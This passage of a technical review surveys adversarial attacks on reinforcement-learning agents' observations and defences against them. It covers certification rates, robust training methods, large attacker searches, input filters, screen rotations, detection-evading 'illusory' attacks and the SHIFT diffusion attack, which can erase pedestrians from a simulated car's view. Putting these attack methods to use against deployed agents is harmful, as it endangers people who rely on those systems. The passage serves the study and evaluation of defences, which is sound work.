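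A rate of 100% supports a stronger conclusion, because an attacker cannot alter an episode in which every state passes. In all 50 Pong episodes that Zhang and colleagues ran, every state passed and the return was 21. If new games start in the same random way, we can be 95% confident that at least 94% of them would have the same result. Even if the agent lost every point in the rest, the average return under attack would be at least 18.5. This is a certified lower bound on the return, but like the bounds from smoothing, it rests on a sample.

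Zhang and colleagues note that even the full rate in Pong does not certify every starting condition, because the game begins at random and nobody can list all the possible beginnings and check the episodes that follow. They compare this with image classification, where a certificate also covers only the pictures in a test set. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore do not call such methods certified defences. They consider the name misleading because the methods provide no certificate on unseen data, and they warn that the name may sound very convincing to people outside the field.

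The guarantee for the return weakens quickly when fewer than 100% of states pass the proof. If an episode contains ten states that fail, and an attacker could cause three different actions in each, finding the lowest return would require playing 3¹⁰, or 59,049, episodes. (Zhang and colleagues print this formula with the two numbers swapped, which would give 1,000.) Even more episodes would be needed if the new ones reached further states that fail.

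Some experimental evidence suggests that the robustness carries over to new situations. Oikarinen and colleagues trained agents on 200 levels of each of three games whose levels are randomly generated, then tested them for 1,000 episodes on levels from the full range. In FruitBot, a PGD attack of size 5/255 reduced an ordinary agent's return on the wider set from 26.1 to 8.5, but reduced the RADIAL agent's only from 26.1 to 25.8.

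Another weakness of the rate is that an agent can earn 100% by ignoring the screen. If it always moves up, no change to the observation can alter its action, so the proof always succeeds. One RADIAL agent, trained with an alternative loss that bounds the ordinary loss from above, came close to this in Freeway. Its rate was 100%, and its return was 21.75 both without an attack and at every budget tested, compared with 33.2 for the usual version. An agent that always moved up would produce the same pattern.

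Oikarinen and colleagues saw a similar result when they raised the margin to three quarters of the lost value. The agent scored 896 in Bank Heist and 4,870 in Road Runner, and both returns stayed the same under PGD up to 5/255. They think the requirement was too strict and the agent had collapsed to a simple policy. A certification rate therefore means little without the clean return.

### Whether the best clean policy is also the best robust one

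Li and colleagues claim that robustness need not reduce return. The claim goes back to CAR-DQN, a method for Atari games that they presented in 2024 and extended in 2025. It depends on consistency, the condition that no allowed perturbation changes which action is truly best. If the ball in Pong is dropping towards the lower corner, for example, "down" is the right move, and it remains right for any screen that differs by one brightness step. The 2024 version assumes consistency, while the 2025 version builds it into the model by allowing the adversary to show only those states in B(s) that have the same best actions as s.

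Under this restriction, the best clean policy takes the same action in s and in every state the adversary may show instead, so the attack has no effect on it. Its return under attack equals its clean return, which is the highest clean return any policy can have, and no other policy can do better under attack. This does not contradict the three-state example, in which no memoryless policy was best from every state, because the adversary there could show a state where the best action was different.

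Li and colleagues prove that a perturbation ball of radius ε can contain a state with a different best action only if its centre is within ε of a state where two actions tie or the optimal Q-values jump. They estimate the total volume of the states this close to a tie or jump at roughly ε^d, where d is the number of inputs, which is vanishingly small for an image. The estimate is right if the ties are isolated points. But two actions usually tie along a whole surface, such as the boundary between states where "up" is best and states where "down" is best, and the layer around that surface can be large.

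A small attack budget ε is not enough on its own to make it rare for an attacker to be able to turn one picture into another with a different best action. Suppose, as an artificial case, that the best action depended on whether the total brightness of an 84 by 84 picture was above or below average. In pictures with random pixels, the total has a standard deviation of about 24, and an attacker with ε = 1/255 can shift it by almost 28. The attacker could therefore move about three quarters of such pictures across the average. This is not an estimate for Atari games such as Pong, whose screens are not random and whose best actions do not depend on total brightness.

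A better argument for the theory is that many of the exceptions hardly matter. Where the Q-values change smoothly, two actions near a tie are almost equally good, so picking the wrong one loses little reward. Mistakes near a jump in the Q-values can lose much more, for instance when a difference of one pixel determines whether the paddle still reaches the ball. An attacker that plans ahead could also cause many small losses that add up.

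### Average errors and largest errors

Even if the best clean policy is robust, an ordinary DQN trained to approximate it is still fragile. Li and colleagues attribute this to training that minimises average error, which can be tiny even when the network is badly wrong in a few states.

In an invented example, an agent observes a single number between 0 and 1, and the best action is always "right". Its network is correct except in 100 intervals, spaced 0.01 apart and each 0.00001 wide, where it outputs "left". Without an attack, the agent goes wrong in 0.1% of states. But every state lies within 0.005 of one of these intervals, so an attacker who can shift the observation by that much can make the agent go left at any time. Li and colleagues prove that such examples exist for every measure of error that averages over states, however small the error. They rule them out by requiring the *largest*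 error in any state (the infinity norm) to be small.

Because the optimal Q-values are unknown, training uses the Bellman error instead of the distance to them. The Bellman error is the difference between Q(s, a) and the reward plus the discounted best Q-value in the next state. The largest error in the Q-values is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the largest Bellman error. For γ = 0.99 that factor is 100, so the Bellman error has to be very small to guarantee accurate Q-values. Li and colleagues also prove that a small average Bellman error does not, in general, guarantee that the largest error in the Q-values is small.

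The proofs show that training on averages permits fragile agents, but not that trained networks contain gaps like those in the example or that removing the largest errors is the only remedy. RADIAL agents, after all, were trained mainly on the ordinary average loss.

Finding the largest error over all possible screens is impossible in practice, so CAR-DQN minimises a substitute for it. Li and colleagues trained agents on four Atari games from five random starts each, and tracked their returns with and without a ten-step PGD attack. The two curves overlapped in every game, which they take as confirmation that the best clean policy and the best robust policy coincide. The overlap is good evidence that PGD did little harm, but it doesn't show that either return was the best possible, since an agent that always took the same action would also produce overlapping curves.

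### Why training may not find it

Later in 2025, much of the same group published *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025), which examines why practical results fell short of the theory. They still held that a policy can be best both with and without an attack, but asked whether training finds that policy. They compared standard PPO with worst-case training, which adjusts the agent to earn as much reward as possible under the strongest attack.

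Both methods use gradient ascent, so both can stop at a policy that no small change improves, even if a much better one exists elsewhere. Li and colleagues argue that the strongest attack creates more such stopping points because it reduces the return of fragile policies sharply and that of robust ones only slightly. A fragile policy on the way to a better one then has a lower return than the policies on either side of it, and the agent stays near the safe, low-return policy where it started.

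They demonstrated this in an environment with two states and two actions that meets the consistency condition exactly. The best clean policy is also the best robust one, yet about a third of the starting policies ended at a poor policy under worst-case training. This example matters more to the dispute than any result on a robot task, because the failure can't be explained by a violation of the condition.

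The larger experiments used simulated robots, for which the consistency condition cannot hold exactly. In each pair of returns, the first was measured without an attack and the second is the lowest average across six attacks. Each figure comes from the median of 17 trained agents.

| Robot (ε) | Standard PPO | Worst-case training | BARPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (0.075) | 3,081 / 79 | 2,101 / 1,001 | 3,684 / 1,340 |
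| Walker2d (0.05) | 4,662 / 336 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 4,732 / 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah (0.15) | 5,048 / −213 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 4,837 / 3,181 |
| Ant (0.15) | 5,381 / −3,107 | 1,709 / 1,648 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

Worst-case training produced an Ant agent that lost only 4% of its return under attack, but its return was low even without an attack. The RADIAL agents trained with the strict margin had a similar result in Atari. In their case, the network could clearly have learned a better robust policy, since agents trained with the usual margin earned about nine times the return in Road Runner under the same attack at 1/255.

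The proposed remedy, BARPO, trains against a milder adversary. Like the MAD attack, this adversary looks for the observation that changes the action distribution most, and it ignores the return. BARPO also mixes in the ordinary training objective. It recovered most of the clean return and had the highest return under attack on all four robots, although on Hopper its lead over the SA penalty was only 4%.

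BARPO only partly closes the gap. Its robots still lost between a third and two thirds of their return under the strongest attack, whereas the policy in the theory would lose none. Some of that loss may be unavoidable for robots. The theory proves that such a policy exists but does not show how to train a network to reach it.

### A certificate for a policy that nobody deploys

The difference between average and largest errors also matters in a recent study of agents that share a space. Ahmed (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks*, trained four agents to reach their goals on an 8 by 8 grid without colliding. At each step, an agent moves in one of four directions or waits. It sees only the 5 by 5 block of cells around it, encoded as 75 zeros and ones that mark obstacles, other agents and a hint towards its goal. All four agents use the same network, so the same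 kind of false observation fools each of them. An agent that turns the wrong way can also block the others.

Without an attack, 95.8% of the agents trained with ordinary PPO reached their goals. This fell to 2.5% under the worst of 21 attack settings, which had budgets of up to 0.20 for each number in the observation. Ahmed then added attacked observations and the SA penalty to the training, and chose the final network by its success under attack. These changes raised the worst-case success rate to 59.2%, with a success rate of 96.7% without an attack.

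A further stage used MACER, a training method from image classification that increases the certified radius of a smoothed network. The program adds Gaussian noise to an observation several times and counts how often the agent still picks its usual action. If that share is p, the smoothed policy keeps the action within an l2 distance of σ · Φ⁻¹(p), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Training rewards a larger radius. The worst result rose further, to 77.5% averaged over three training runs, and the success rate without an attack was 95.0%. The average gain across all attack settings was much smaller, at 2.4 percentage points.

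Ahmed also reports the average certified radius over a sample of visited states. The certificate applies only to a policy that takes the most frequent action over many noisy copies of an observation, but the agents act on single observations without added noise. Ahmed acknowledges this and uses the certificate only as a sanity check on how smooth the learned policy is.

The proof does not transfer to an agent that runs without noise, as the agent with 100 narrow gaps shows. With noise of standard deviation 0.05, it would still choose "right" about 99.9% of the time in the middle of its range, which certifies a radius of about 0.15 for the smoothed policy. Averaging over noisy copies hides the gaps but doesn't remove them from the deployed agent, so without the noise an attacker needs to change the observation by only 0.005.

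Training for a large radius can also harm the deployed agent. When Ahmed used the same MACER objective after training to distil the finished policy into a new one, clean success collapsed. It stayed high only when the agents kept playing and learning from rewards while training on that objective. The evidence for the agents' robustness is therefore the attack tests, which used FGSM, PGD from a single random start and three kinds of sensor noise.

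## What happened when defences were tested again

Researchers who propose a defence usually also choose the attacks that test it, so a high return under attack may only reflect a weak search for attacks. The clearest check is to attack the same agent again with more effort, as Sun and colleagues did with ATLA. In 2026, Andam and colleagues retrained several defences under the same conditions and tested every agent with far more attackers than earlier papers had used.

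### 2,328 attackers for each agent

The study covers eight training methods on three simulated robots, at the usual perturbation budgets. Andam and colleagues trained 1,296 PA-AD attackers, 600 SA-RL attackers and 432 Robust Sarsa (RS) attackers against each agent. They write that every attacker had different settings, but the grids in their appendix contain 776 combinations, each run from three random starts.

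Andam and colleagues compare their search with earlier papers that used 30, 50 or 216 attackers. Some earlier searches were larger than those counts imply, since Zhang and colleagues trained 130 to 230 networks to attack each agent in 2021, but the new search is still at least ten times as large. It also covers a wider range of learning rates, fiftyfold for SA-RL compared with tenfold in Zhang and colleagues' search. Zhang and colleagues wrote that taking the lowest result from so many attackers "guarantees the strength of this attack", but PA-AD lowered several of their figures later the same year.

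In each cell below, the first number is the return without an attack. The second is the lowest return under any of the three kinds of attack, followed by the attack that caused it.

| Training | HalfCheetah (ε = 0.15) | Hopper (ε = 0.075) | Walker2d (ε = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA penalty | 4,903 / 3,796 (RS) | 3,555 / 1,129 (SA-RL) | 6,129 / 401 (SA-RL) |
| RaC-SA | 4,983 / 4,802 (RS) | 2,276 / 1,074 (SA-RL) | 5,763 / 3,866 (SA-RL) |
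| RADIAL | 4,054 / 4,028 (RS) | 3,487 / 859 (RS) | 3,114 / 543 (RS) |
| RADIAL with SA penalty | 5,272 / 4,614 (RS) | 2,877 / 1,054 (SA-RL) | 4,588 / 3,977 (PA-AD) |
| RaC-Radial | 5,903 / 3,728 (SA-RL) | 2,617 / 1,487 (SA-RL) | 5,585 / 4,644 (PA-AD) |
| WocaR-RL | 5,666 / −89 (SA-RL) | 3,317 / 596 (RS) | 6,403 / 185 (RS) |
| WocaR-RL with SA penalty | 4,786 / 4,397 (RS) | 3,147 / 1,151 (RS) | 4,800 / 4,444 (RS) |
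| RaC-Mono | 5,335 / 4,670 (RS) | 2,782 / 1,157 (RS) | 4,434 / 1,603 (PA-AD) |

A defence's success on one robot did not reliably carry over to another. RADIAL lost less than 1% of its return on HalfCheetah but more than 80% on Walker2d. The SA penalty, used by itself, kept most of the agent's return on HalfCheetah, but on Walker2d the return fell from 6,129 to 401. WocaR-RL failed on all three robots.

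The WocaR-RL result doesn't refute the 2022 paper, because the version that Liang and colleagues published already included a weighted form of the SA penalty. The row that combines WocaR-RL with SA is therefore the fairer comparison. On HalfCheetah that agent kept 4,397, slightly more than the 4,269 reported in 2022. On Walker2d it kept 4,444, up from 2,722, and on Hopper it kept 1,151, down from 2,390. If weak testing had inflated all the original figures, the retested agents should have done worse on every robot. They did worse only on Hopper, and that drop may also come from differences in training.

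On Walker2d, the SA penalty, RADIAL and WocaR-RL each failed alone, but adding the penalty to either of the other two produced an agent that kept a reward of about 4,000 or more. Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, offer a possible reason. They distinguish between two weaknesses, networks that react too sharply to small changes and plans that are risky when observations are unreliable. The SA penalty addresses the first. They argue that it was not robust enough against stronger attacks because the 2020 work had no practical attacker that accounted for long-term reward. The Walker2d results are consistent with this, though on HalfCheetah the penalty and RADIAL each did well alone.

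### RaC: setting a limit on the loss

The three methods whose names begin with RaC, for "robustness as a constraint", are Andam and colleagues' own. RaC-SA and RaC-Radial start from the largest loss the agent may suffer under attack, expressed as a share η of its clean return. After each round of training, the program updates the penalty's weight λ:

λ ← max(0, λ + ν · (estimated loss − η · |clean return|))

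where ν is a step size. With a clean return of 4,000 and η = 20%, the permitted loss is 800, so an estimated loss of 1,000 raises the weight and one of 600 lowers it. RaC-Mono has a different target, which is that the worst-case return should not fall from one update to the next.

On each robot, one of the RaC methods had the highest return under its strongest attack. The largest improvement over the SA penalty alone came on Walker2d, where RaC-SA had a return of 3,866 instead of 401. But RaC-Radial did worse on HalfCheetah than RADIAL, both with and without the penalty. On Hopper, RaC-SA was slightly less robust than the SA penalty alone and had a much lower clean return. RaC-Mono had a return of only 1,603 on Walker2d, compared with 4,444 for WocaR-RL with the penalty. Andam and colleagues suggest that requiring only steady improvement in the worst case may not push training strongly enough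 towards robust behaviour.

The new methods still require tuning η. Under RS attacks on HalfCheetah, RaC-Radial's return was 888 with η = 10% and 4,680 with η = 20%. Judging by the matching returns, the RaC-SA agents in the main comparison used 50% on HalfCheetah, 20% on Hopper and 10% on Walker2d. Andam and colleagues recommend 20% as the most consistent value.

η also does not cap the loss that an attack causes. The RaC-SA walker, apparently trained with a limit of 10%, lost 33% of its return under attack. This may be partly because η applies to the discounted return, in which a fall late in the episode counts for little.

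It is also unclear how much the weight adapts. RaC-SA estimates the loss with the corrected bound on return, whose constant is 20,000 times the largest reward when γ = 0.99. With η = 20%, the estimate stays within the limit only if an attacker can change the action distribution by an average distance of no more than 0.001. If agents rarely meet this requirement, the weight would climb to its maximum, which Andam and colleagues set between 0.05 and 1, and then act as an ordinary fixed penalty. Their training curves plot returns but not the weight, so they don't show whether this happened.

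### Choosing the agent to report

Each cell in the table describes one agent. Andam and colleagues trained agents with many settings, kept those with a high clean return and discarded those that did badly against 40 RS attackers. They then ran the full search on the rest and reported the agent that did best under attack. The table therefore shows what a method can achieve with careful tuning and some luck. Zhang and colleagues reported the median of 21 agents, which is a better guide to a typical training run.

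Forty attackers can easily miss a weakness. If only one attacker in 216 succeeds, as in Sun and colleagues' SA-RL test, 40 attackers would all fail 83% of the time, and 600 would all fail 6% of the time. Selecting for a high clean return may also have excluded slower but more robust agents. The original SA agent on Walker2d had a clean return of 4,487 and kept 1,042 under PA-AD, while the retrained one was faster and kept 401. The new figure doesn't establish how the original agent would have performed, because nobody ran the new attackers against it.

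Andam and colleagues' averaging method can also hide failures. They ran 1,000 episodes per attacker and report the interquartile mean, which ignores the best and worst quarters of episodes. If a robot scores 5,000 in four episodes out of five and falls over in the fifth, scoring nothing, its ordinary mean is 4,000 but its interquartile mean is 5,000, and the standard deviation between episodes is 2,000. RaC-Radial's result on Walker2d under RS attacks looks much like this, at 4,849 with a standard deviation of 2,002. Its ordinary mean may therefore be well below 4,849, and its lead over WocaR-RL with the SA penalty, whose returns varied less, is uncertain. The published figures are upper limits on the worst-case interquartile mean, but the worst-case ordinary mean could be lower than any of them.

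Andam and colleagues tuned both their own methods and the competing ones. This is common in the field. Liang and colleagues, for example, retrained the ATLA and PA-ATLA agents they compared with WocaR-RL. Giving all agents the same network and 2 million training steps makes the comparison fairer, but researchers still have more reason to tune their own method carefully.

### RoAd-RL: filters in front of the agent

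Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026), in *RoAd-RL*, tested defences that process observations before they reach an already trained agent. They trained six agents using DQN, PPO and SAC (used here for continuous actions) on two tasks, landing a spacecraft (LunarLander) and driving on a motorway (Highway). With four attack conditions (three attacks and no attack) and eight defence options (including no defence), there are 192 combinations, and the paper reports scores for 126 of them.

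The simplest defence averages the last three observations. Feature squeezing rounds each reading to one of 16 levels, outlier clipping limits unusually high or low readings, and a detector replaces suspicious observations with the last one it classified as clean. Mohan and colleagues measured the return at five attack budgets from 0 to 0.05 and divided the area under the curve by the area for the undisturbed agent. A score of 1 means no loss, and a negative score means the agent's return averaged below zero across the range of budgets. The table shows some of their results.

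| Agent and attack | No defence | Averaging | Squeezing | Outlier clipping | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander DQN, FGSM | 0.793 | 0.805 | 0.547 | −0.453 | −2.018 |
| LunarLander SAC, PGD | 0.590 | 0.752 | 0.346 | −0.846 | −0.634 |
| Highway SAC, PGD | 1.004 | 0.530 | 0.979 | 0.302 | 0.170 |
| Highway PPO, PGD | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

In three of these four rows, clipping and the detector did far more damage than the attacks. Averaging almost halved the score of the SAC driver, which PGD had not harmed, yet Mohan and colleagues conclude that averaging "consistently achieves strong performance".

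None of the attacks took the defence into account. In the software, the attack receives the agent's network, the budget, the step number and a random seed, and changes the observation before the defence is applied. It computes the change that would most mislead an undefended agent. Changes that point in different directions from step to step partly cancel out when averaged, but an attacker who knew about the averaging could push a reading in the same direction at every step, shifting the average of three observations by the full amount. The improvement from 0.590 to 0.752 might therefore disappear under an adaptive attack.

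Evidence that a defence harms the agent is valid even if the attacker ignored the defence, because the best adaptive attacker can do at least as much damage.

The attacks had another weakness. On the LunarLander DQN, PGD left a score of 0.848, doing less harm than the single-step FGSM. Mohan and colleagues gave PGD ten steps of ε/10 each, so whenever the gradient for a reading changes direction, that reading can't reach the edge of the ball and part of the budget goes unused. They also limited the l-infinity norm for agents with discrete actions but the l2 norm for those with continuous actions, so the same ε gives the SAC agents a smaller ball.

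The Highway PPO agent scored 1.000 in all 21 reported combinations of attack and defence, even with the defences that badly impaired the SAC driving agent. This is what one would expect if it always chose the same action, whatever it observed. Mohan and colleagues instead take the Highway results as a sign that agents there are largely robust.

### RobustRLlib: what a defence was built for

*RobustRLlib* covers 17 robust training methods and 273 settings, but most of its tests change the environment rather than the observations. The largest comparison tested 14 robust and six standard methods under 220 changes, such as stronger gravity, weaker motors or more friction. The robust methods scored higher on average, by 10.3 points under the mildest changes and 5.1 under the most severe, on a scale where 0 and 100 correspond to reference scores for each task.

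A smaller set of tests on Hopper included random sensor noise and the MAD attack, with budgets of 0.02 and 0.05. The usual budget for this robot in attack papers is 0.075, and MAD doesn't plan beyond the current step. The tests included no learned attackers, so they are much weaker than those of Andam and colleagues.

One headline finding is that the kind of change a method was designed for does not reliably predict its strengths. The evidence for this is mixed, because the stated target was a useful but incomplete guide to the two leading methods that learn by interacting with the environment. ATLA with the SA penalty did best when observations changed, which is what it was built for, but it also led when actions were altered. A method that trains in simulators with randomly varied physics did best when the physics changed, and it also led when actions were delayed. Among methods that learn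 from a fixed set of recorded data, different ones led on different changes.

It is also unclear how the MAD attack could have tested ATLA on observations. According to the software's description, the attack works only on networks without memory, but this version of ATLA uses an LSTM, which has memory.

The benchmark accounts for chance in training better than the larger attack search does, because it averages five training runs per method, while Andam and colleagues report one chosen agent. But the benchmark's scores are averages over changes fixed in advance, so a method can score well and still be vulnerable to a single change that an attacker would look for.

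### The price of a convincing test

Andam and colleagues needed about 1,382 processor hours for a full search against one agent: 935 for PA-AD, 275 for SA-RL and 172 for RS. Training an agent took only two to three hours. Testing all eight methods on three robots took 33,168 processor hours, or nearly four years on a single processor, not counting the tests used to choose the agents. Testing 21 agents per method, as many as Zhang and colleagues trained, would have taken about 29,000 processor hours for one method on one robot.

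PA-AD took two thirds of the total time but produced the lowest return in only three of the 24 cases. RS, the oldest of the three attacks and the quickest to run, produced the lowest return in 13 cases and came within 5% of it in four more. It did so even though Andam and colleagues had already discarded agents that did badly against RS.

In the remaining seven cases, RS alone would have been misleading. RaC-Radial on HalfCheetah scored 4,681 under RS, slightly more than the 4,614 of RADIAL with the SA penalty, but SA-RL reduced RaC-Radial's score to 3,728. RaC-Mono on Walker2d scored 2,667 under RS but only 1,603 under PA-AD. It is therefore sensible to test with RS first, stop if the agent fails, and use the attackers that need more compute only on agents that survive.

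A convincing test also needs attackers trained against the complete agent, including any filter, memory or added noise. It should cover several training runs, not just the best, and report the ordinary average return as well as any trimmed average. After choosing an agent, researchers should test it with new attackers, because an agent selected for surviving one set may be weak against others. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) uses the same attacker grids as Andam and colleagues, but adds a random search that draws settings from continuous ranges. Attackers with settings drawn this way would suit this final test. Publishing the trained networks matters too, because others can then attack the original agents without retraining them.

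Nakanishi and colleagues avoid the extra experience that ATLA needs for training by deriving the attacker from the agent's own value estimates. This doesn't reduce the work of testing, because those estimates may be wrong and a tester can't safely rely on them.

The time that testing takes also creates a bias towards optimistic claims. Each extra hour of testing can only make a defence look worse, while an hour spent tuning its training may make it look better. After 172 hours of RS attacks, Andam and colleagues could have reported 4,681 for RaC-Radial on HalfCheetah. They spent another 1,210 hours and reported 3,728. A rival paper that stopped after the quicker attacks would seem to have the better defence, unless readers compared how hard each team had searched. Certificates create the opposite incentive, because a tighter proof or more test episodes usually raise the guaranteed figure.

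## Attacks outside the perturbation ball

The defences and certificates so far assume that the attacker keeps the altered observation within a small numerical distance of the true one, usually on the grounds that small changes are hard to notice. For images, this distance poorly predicts which changes people notice.

Suppose a pedestrian fills ten pixels of an 84 by 84 frame, and each of these pixels differs from the road behind her by half the range from black to white. Replacing them with road gives a clean picture of an empty road, but the change has an l-infinity distance of 0.5, more than 120 times the usual Atari budget of 1/255. Noise of 15/255 on every pixel has an l-infinity distance of only 0.06, but it makes the whole frame visibly grainy and leaves the pedestrian in place. The l2 norm reverses the order, with a distance of 1.6 for removing the pedestrian and 4.9 for adding the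 noise.

### Rotated, shifted and brightened screens

Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, tested changes that need no knowledge of the agent's network. She rotated the screen by a few degrees, shifted it by one or two pixels, tilted its perspective, blurred it, altered its brightness and contrast, or added image compression artefacts, applying the same change to every frame. She compared these changes with Carlini and Wagner's attack, which uses the network to look for the smallest change that alters the agent's action.

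The simple changes harmed ordinary agents in five Atari games about as much as the calculated Carlini–Wagner attack did. Rotating the screen by 1.4 degrees left the Bank Heist agent with 2 points, compared with 15 under the attack. Shifting the screen by one pixel left the James Bond agent with 70 points, compared with 285 under the attack. In Pong, every change brought the score to −19.4 or lower.

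Korkmaz used LPIPS to measure how visible the changes were. LPIPS approximates human judgements of similarity by running two pictures through an image-recognition network and comparing the network's internal activations. A lower score means the pictures look more alike. In Pong, the tilted frames scored 0.014 and the Carlini–Wagner frames 0.613. The simple changes were not always less visible. In Bank Heist, the blurred frames scored 0.167 and the Carlini–Wagner frames 0.066. The strength of each change also differed from game to game, so an attacker would need to know the game or try several settings.

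She then applied the same changes to agents trained with SA-DQN and RADIAL, which protect them within the perturbation ball. The table shows how much of the possible score each agent lost, where 100% means its score fell to a fixed minimum for the game.

| Change | Bank Heist: SA-DQN | RADIAL | Ordinary | Pong: SA-DQN | RADIAL | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 88.1% | 95.9% | 97.1% | 100% | 100% | 99.6% |
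| Compression artefacts | 96.0% | 100% | 98.4% | 100% | 100% | 96.2% |
| Perspective | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.2% | 100% | 99.6% |
| Blurring | 0.3% | 98.5% | 98.3% | 80.5% | 90.1% | 100% |
| Rotation | 100% | 99.2% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.0% |
| Shifting | 100% | 100% | 98.9% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Robust training gave almost no protection here, except that SA-DQN resisted blurring remarkably well in Bank Heist. Korkmaz argues that it even makes agents more fragile than ordinary training does. The table doesn't show this, because the ordinary agents collapsed too. Her evidence comes from tests with changes of varying strength, in which raising the brightness by anything from 3.1 to 20 made a robustly trained agent collapse but hardly affected an ordinary one. If brightness runs from 0 to 255, as these numbers suggest, even the smallest of these increases is three times the usual training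 budget.

Her explanation is that attacks such as Carlini and Wagner's mostly add fine detail that varies from pixel to pixel, whereas a change of brightness alters large areas of the image. Training an agent to resist fine changes may make it more sensitive to broad ones. Her frequency analysis confirms that the changes differ in this way, but it doesn't show that the difference causes the collapse.

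Sun, Liu and colleagues later repeated four of the changes in Pong and Freeway in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025). SA-DQN scored higher than an ordinary DQN in five of the eight comparisons and the same in one. It scored lower in the other two, where the Freeway screen was rotated or shifted. There is therefore good evidence that robustness inside the ball doesn't carry over to rotations and shifts. Whether robust training leaves agents worse off seems to depend on the game, the change and its strength.

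Korkmaz (2024), in *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the weak spots directly. At each visited state, she computes the direction in which a tiny change to the image would most quickly turn the agent away from its usual action, then finds the pixel pattern these directions have most in common. She reports that robustly trained agents are sensitive to different patterns than ordinary agents are, and that their sensitivity varies far more over time. This suggests that robust training moves the weak spots instead of removing them, although the patterns don't measure how much an attacker could reduce the agent's return.

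### Illusory attacks

A false observation can also be detectable because it doesn't fit the ones before it. If a robot's reported position jumps back and forth in a way no real robot could, a simple program can detect the attack, even if each jump is small. *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) therefore replaced the usual limit on perturbation size with a limit on detectability. The attacker minimises the agent's return while keeping the Kullback–Leibler divergence between normal and attacked sequences of observations and actions below a threshold. At a divergence of zero, nobody who sees only those sequences can do better than guess whether an attack is under way.

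Their smallest example has one step. The agent starts in state A with probability 1/3 or in state B with probability 2/3, and each state calls for a different action. An attacker who always reports the wrong state cuts the expected return from 1 to 0, but the agent may notice the attack because it now sees A in two thirds of episodes instead of one third. A perfect illusory attack always reports A as B, and reports B as A half the time. The agent then sees A in one third of episodes, as it would without an attack, and its expected return falls to 1/6.

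In longer tasks, the attacker picks a false starting state and simulates how it would change under the agent's actual moves. In CartPole, for instance, it could show a left-leaning pole as leaning right. The agent then sees a pole that responds normally to its pushes, while the real pole falls over. This version needs a simulator of the environment and a symmetry to exploit. Franzmeyer and colleagues also trained attackers by reinforcement learning, with a penalty that rises when the attack becomes too easy to detect.

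Franzmeyer and colleagues tested the attacks on CartPole, a pendulum and two simulated robots, with an l2 budget of 0.2 at each step. A detector trained on normal episodes, and tuned to raise a false alarm 3% of the time, caught older attacks almost every time but seldom caught the learned illusory ones. Without a detector, the older attacks did more damage. When the researchers counted every detected attack as a failure, the illusory attacks did the most damage on average.

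Ten people then watched videos of CartPole and the pendulum. They recognised the older attacks as suspicious, but called normal and illusory episodes unsuspicious almost equally often. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference between the two.

Two existing defences, smoothing and ATLA, also helped less at the larger budget. At a small budget, which the paper gives as 0.02 in one sentence and 0.05 in another, smoothing improved performance under attack by 61% on average and ATLA by 10%. At 0.2, the improvements were 15% and 8%. Franzmeyer and colleagues conclude that software alone may not be enough, and call for better detectors and for hardware that protects the path from sensor to agent.

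### Restoring the true observation

Two defences from 2024 try to undo the attack before the agent acts. Both use a *diffusion model*, a network that learns to turn noise into a plausible picture in small steps.

*Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (Sun and Zheng, 2024) presented the method later called DP-DQN. The agent picks the action with the best worst case, as CARRL does, but it follows this rule during training as well as afterwards. The rule can make the agent very cautious, because the worst state it considers may lie up to 2ε from the true one.

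To reduce this caution, the agent narrows down where it could be. Suppose a robot on a line observes its position as 10, and the attacker can shift each observation by up to 2. The robot must be between 8 and 12. It moves exactly one step to the right, so it is now between 9 and 13. If it then observes 13, it must also be between 11 and 15, which leaves only 11 to 13. In large continuous state spaces, where exact ranges are impractical, a recurrent network produces a set of guesses about the true state instead.

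In Atari games, Sun and Zheng's defence relies mainly on the diffusion model. Adding noise to every pixel almost always produces a screen that could never appear in the game, so they train the model on valid screens and use it to clean each observation before the agent acts. The agent doesn't need to know the attacker's budget.

DMBP, by Yang and Xu, uses a diffusion model in a similar way at test time, to reconstruct the true current state from recent observations that may be false. In tests by Sun, Liu and colleagues, it coped well with milder versions of Korkmaz's changes. When the Pong screen was rotated by one degree, an ordinary DQN fell to −20 points, while an agent with DMBP scored 14.6. After DMBP was trained further on rotated and shifted frames, the agent still scored 20 points under a three-degree rotation.

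Sun and Zheng noted a weakness they did not address, which is that an attacker might learn to manipulate the agent's belief about its true state.

### SHIFT: realistic pictures with a different meaning

A year later, Xiaolin Sun (not Yanchao Sun, who led the PA-AD group) and Zizhan Zheng worked with two colleagues to build SHIFT, an attack that defeated their own defence by using a diffusion model to generate false observations. They argue that recent defences had looked strong because noise inside the ball, even at 15/255, barely changes what a picture means. A pedestrian obscured by noise is still in the same place, so a good denoising program can recover her.

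SHIFT has three main parts. The first is a diffusion model trained on undisturbed play, which generates the next frame from the last four frames and actions. On its own, it would produce something close to the true frame. The second part adjusts the frame at every generation step so that the agent chooses an action with a low Q-value in the true state, the same objective as in the corrected gradient attack of 2020. The third part is an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and reconstructs it. It was trained only on real frames, so it reconstructs unrealistic ones badly, and SHIFT uses the reconstruction error to make the generated frame more realistic.

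The attack has two versions. SHIFT-O draws each frame to follow the *true* history. In a driving simulator example, it removes the people and bicycles from a crossing but leaves the rest of the street unchanged. SHIFT-I draws each frame to follow the *false* history that the agent has already seen. It can make the car appear to have passed the crossing when the crossing is still ahead. In both cases, the sensible response to the image is to keep driving.

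In SHIFT-O, a pedestrian may vanish between two frames, which a careful observer could notice. SHIFT-I is consistent over time but drifts from reality, so a single true observation would expose it. Sun and colleagues call this a trilemma because no attack so far does well at changing an observation's meaning, fitting the history and staying close to the true state at once.

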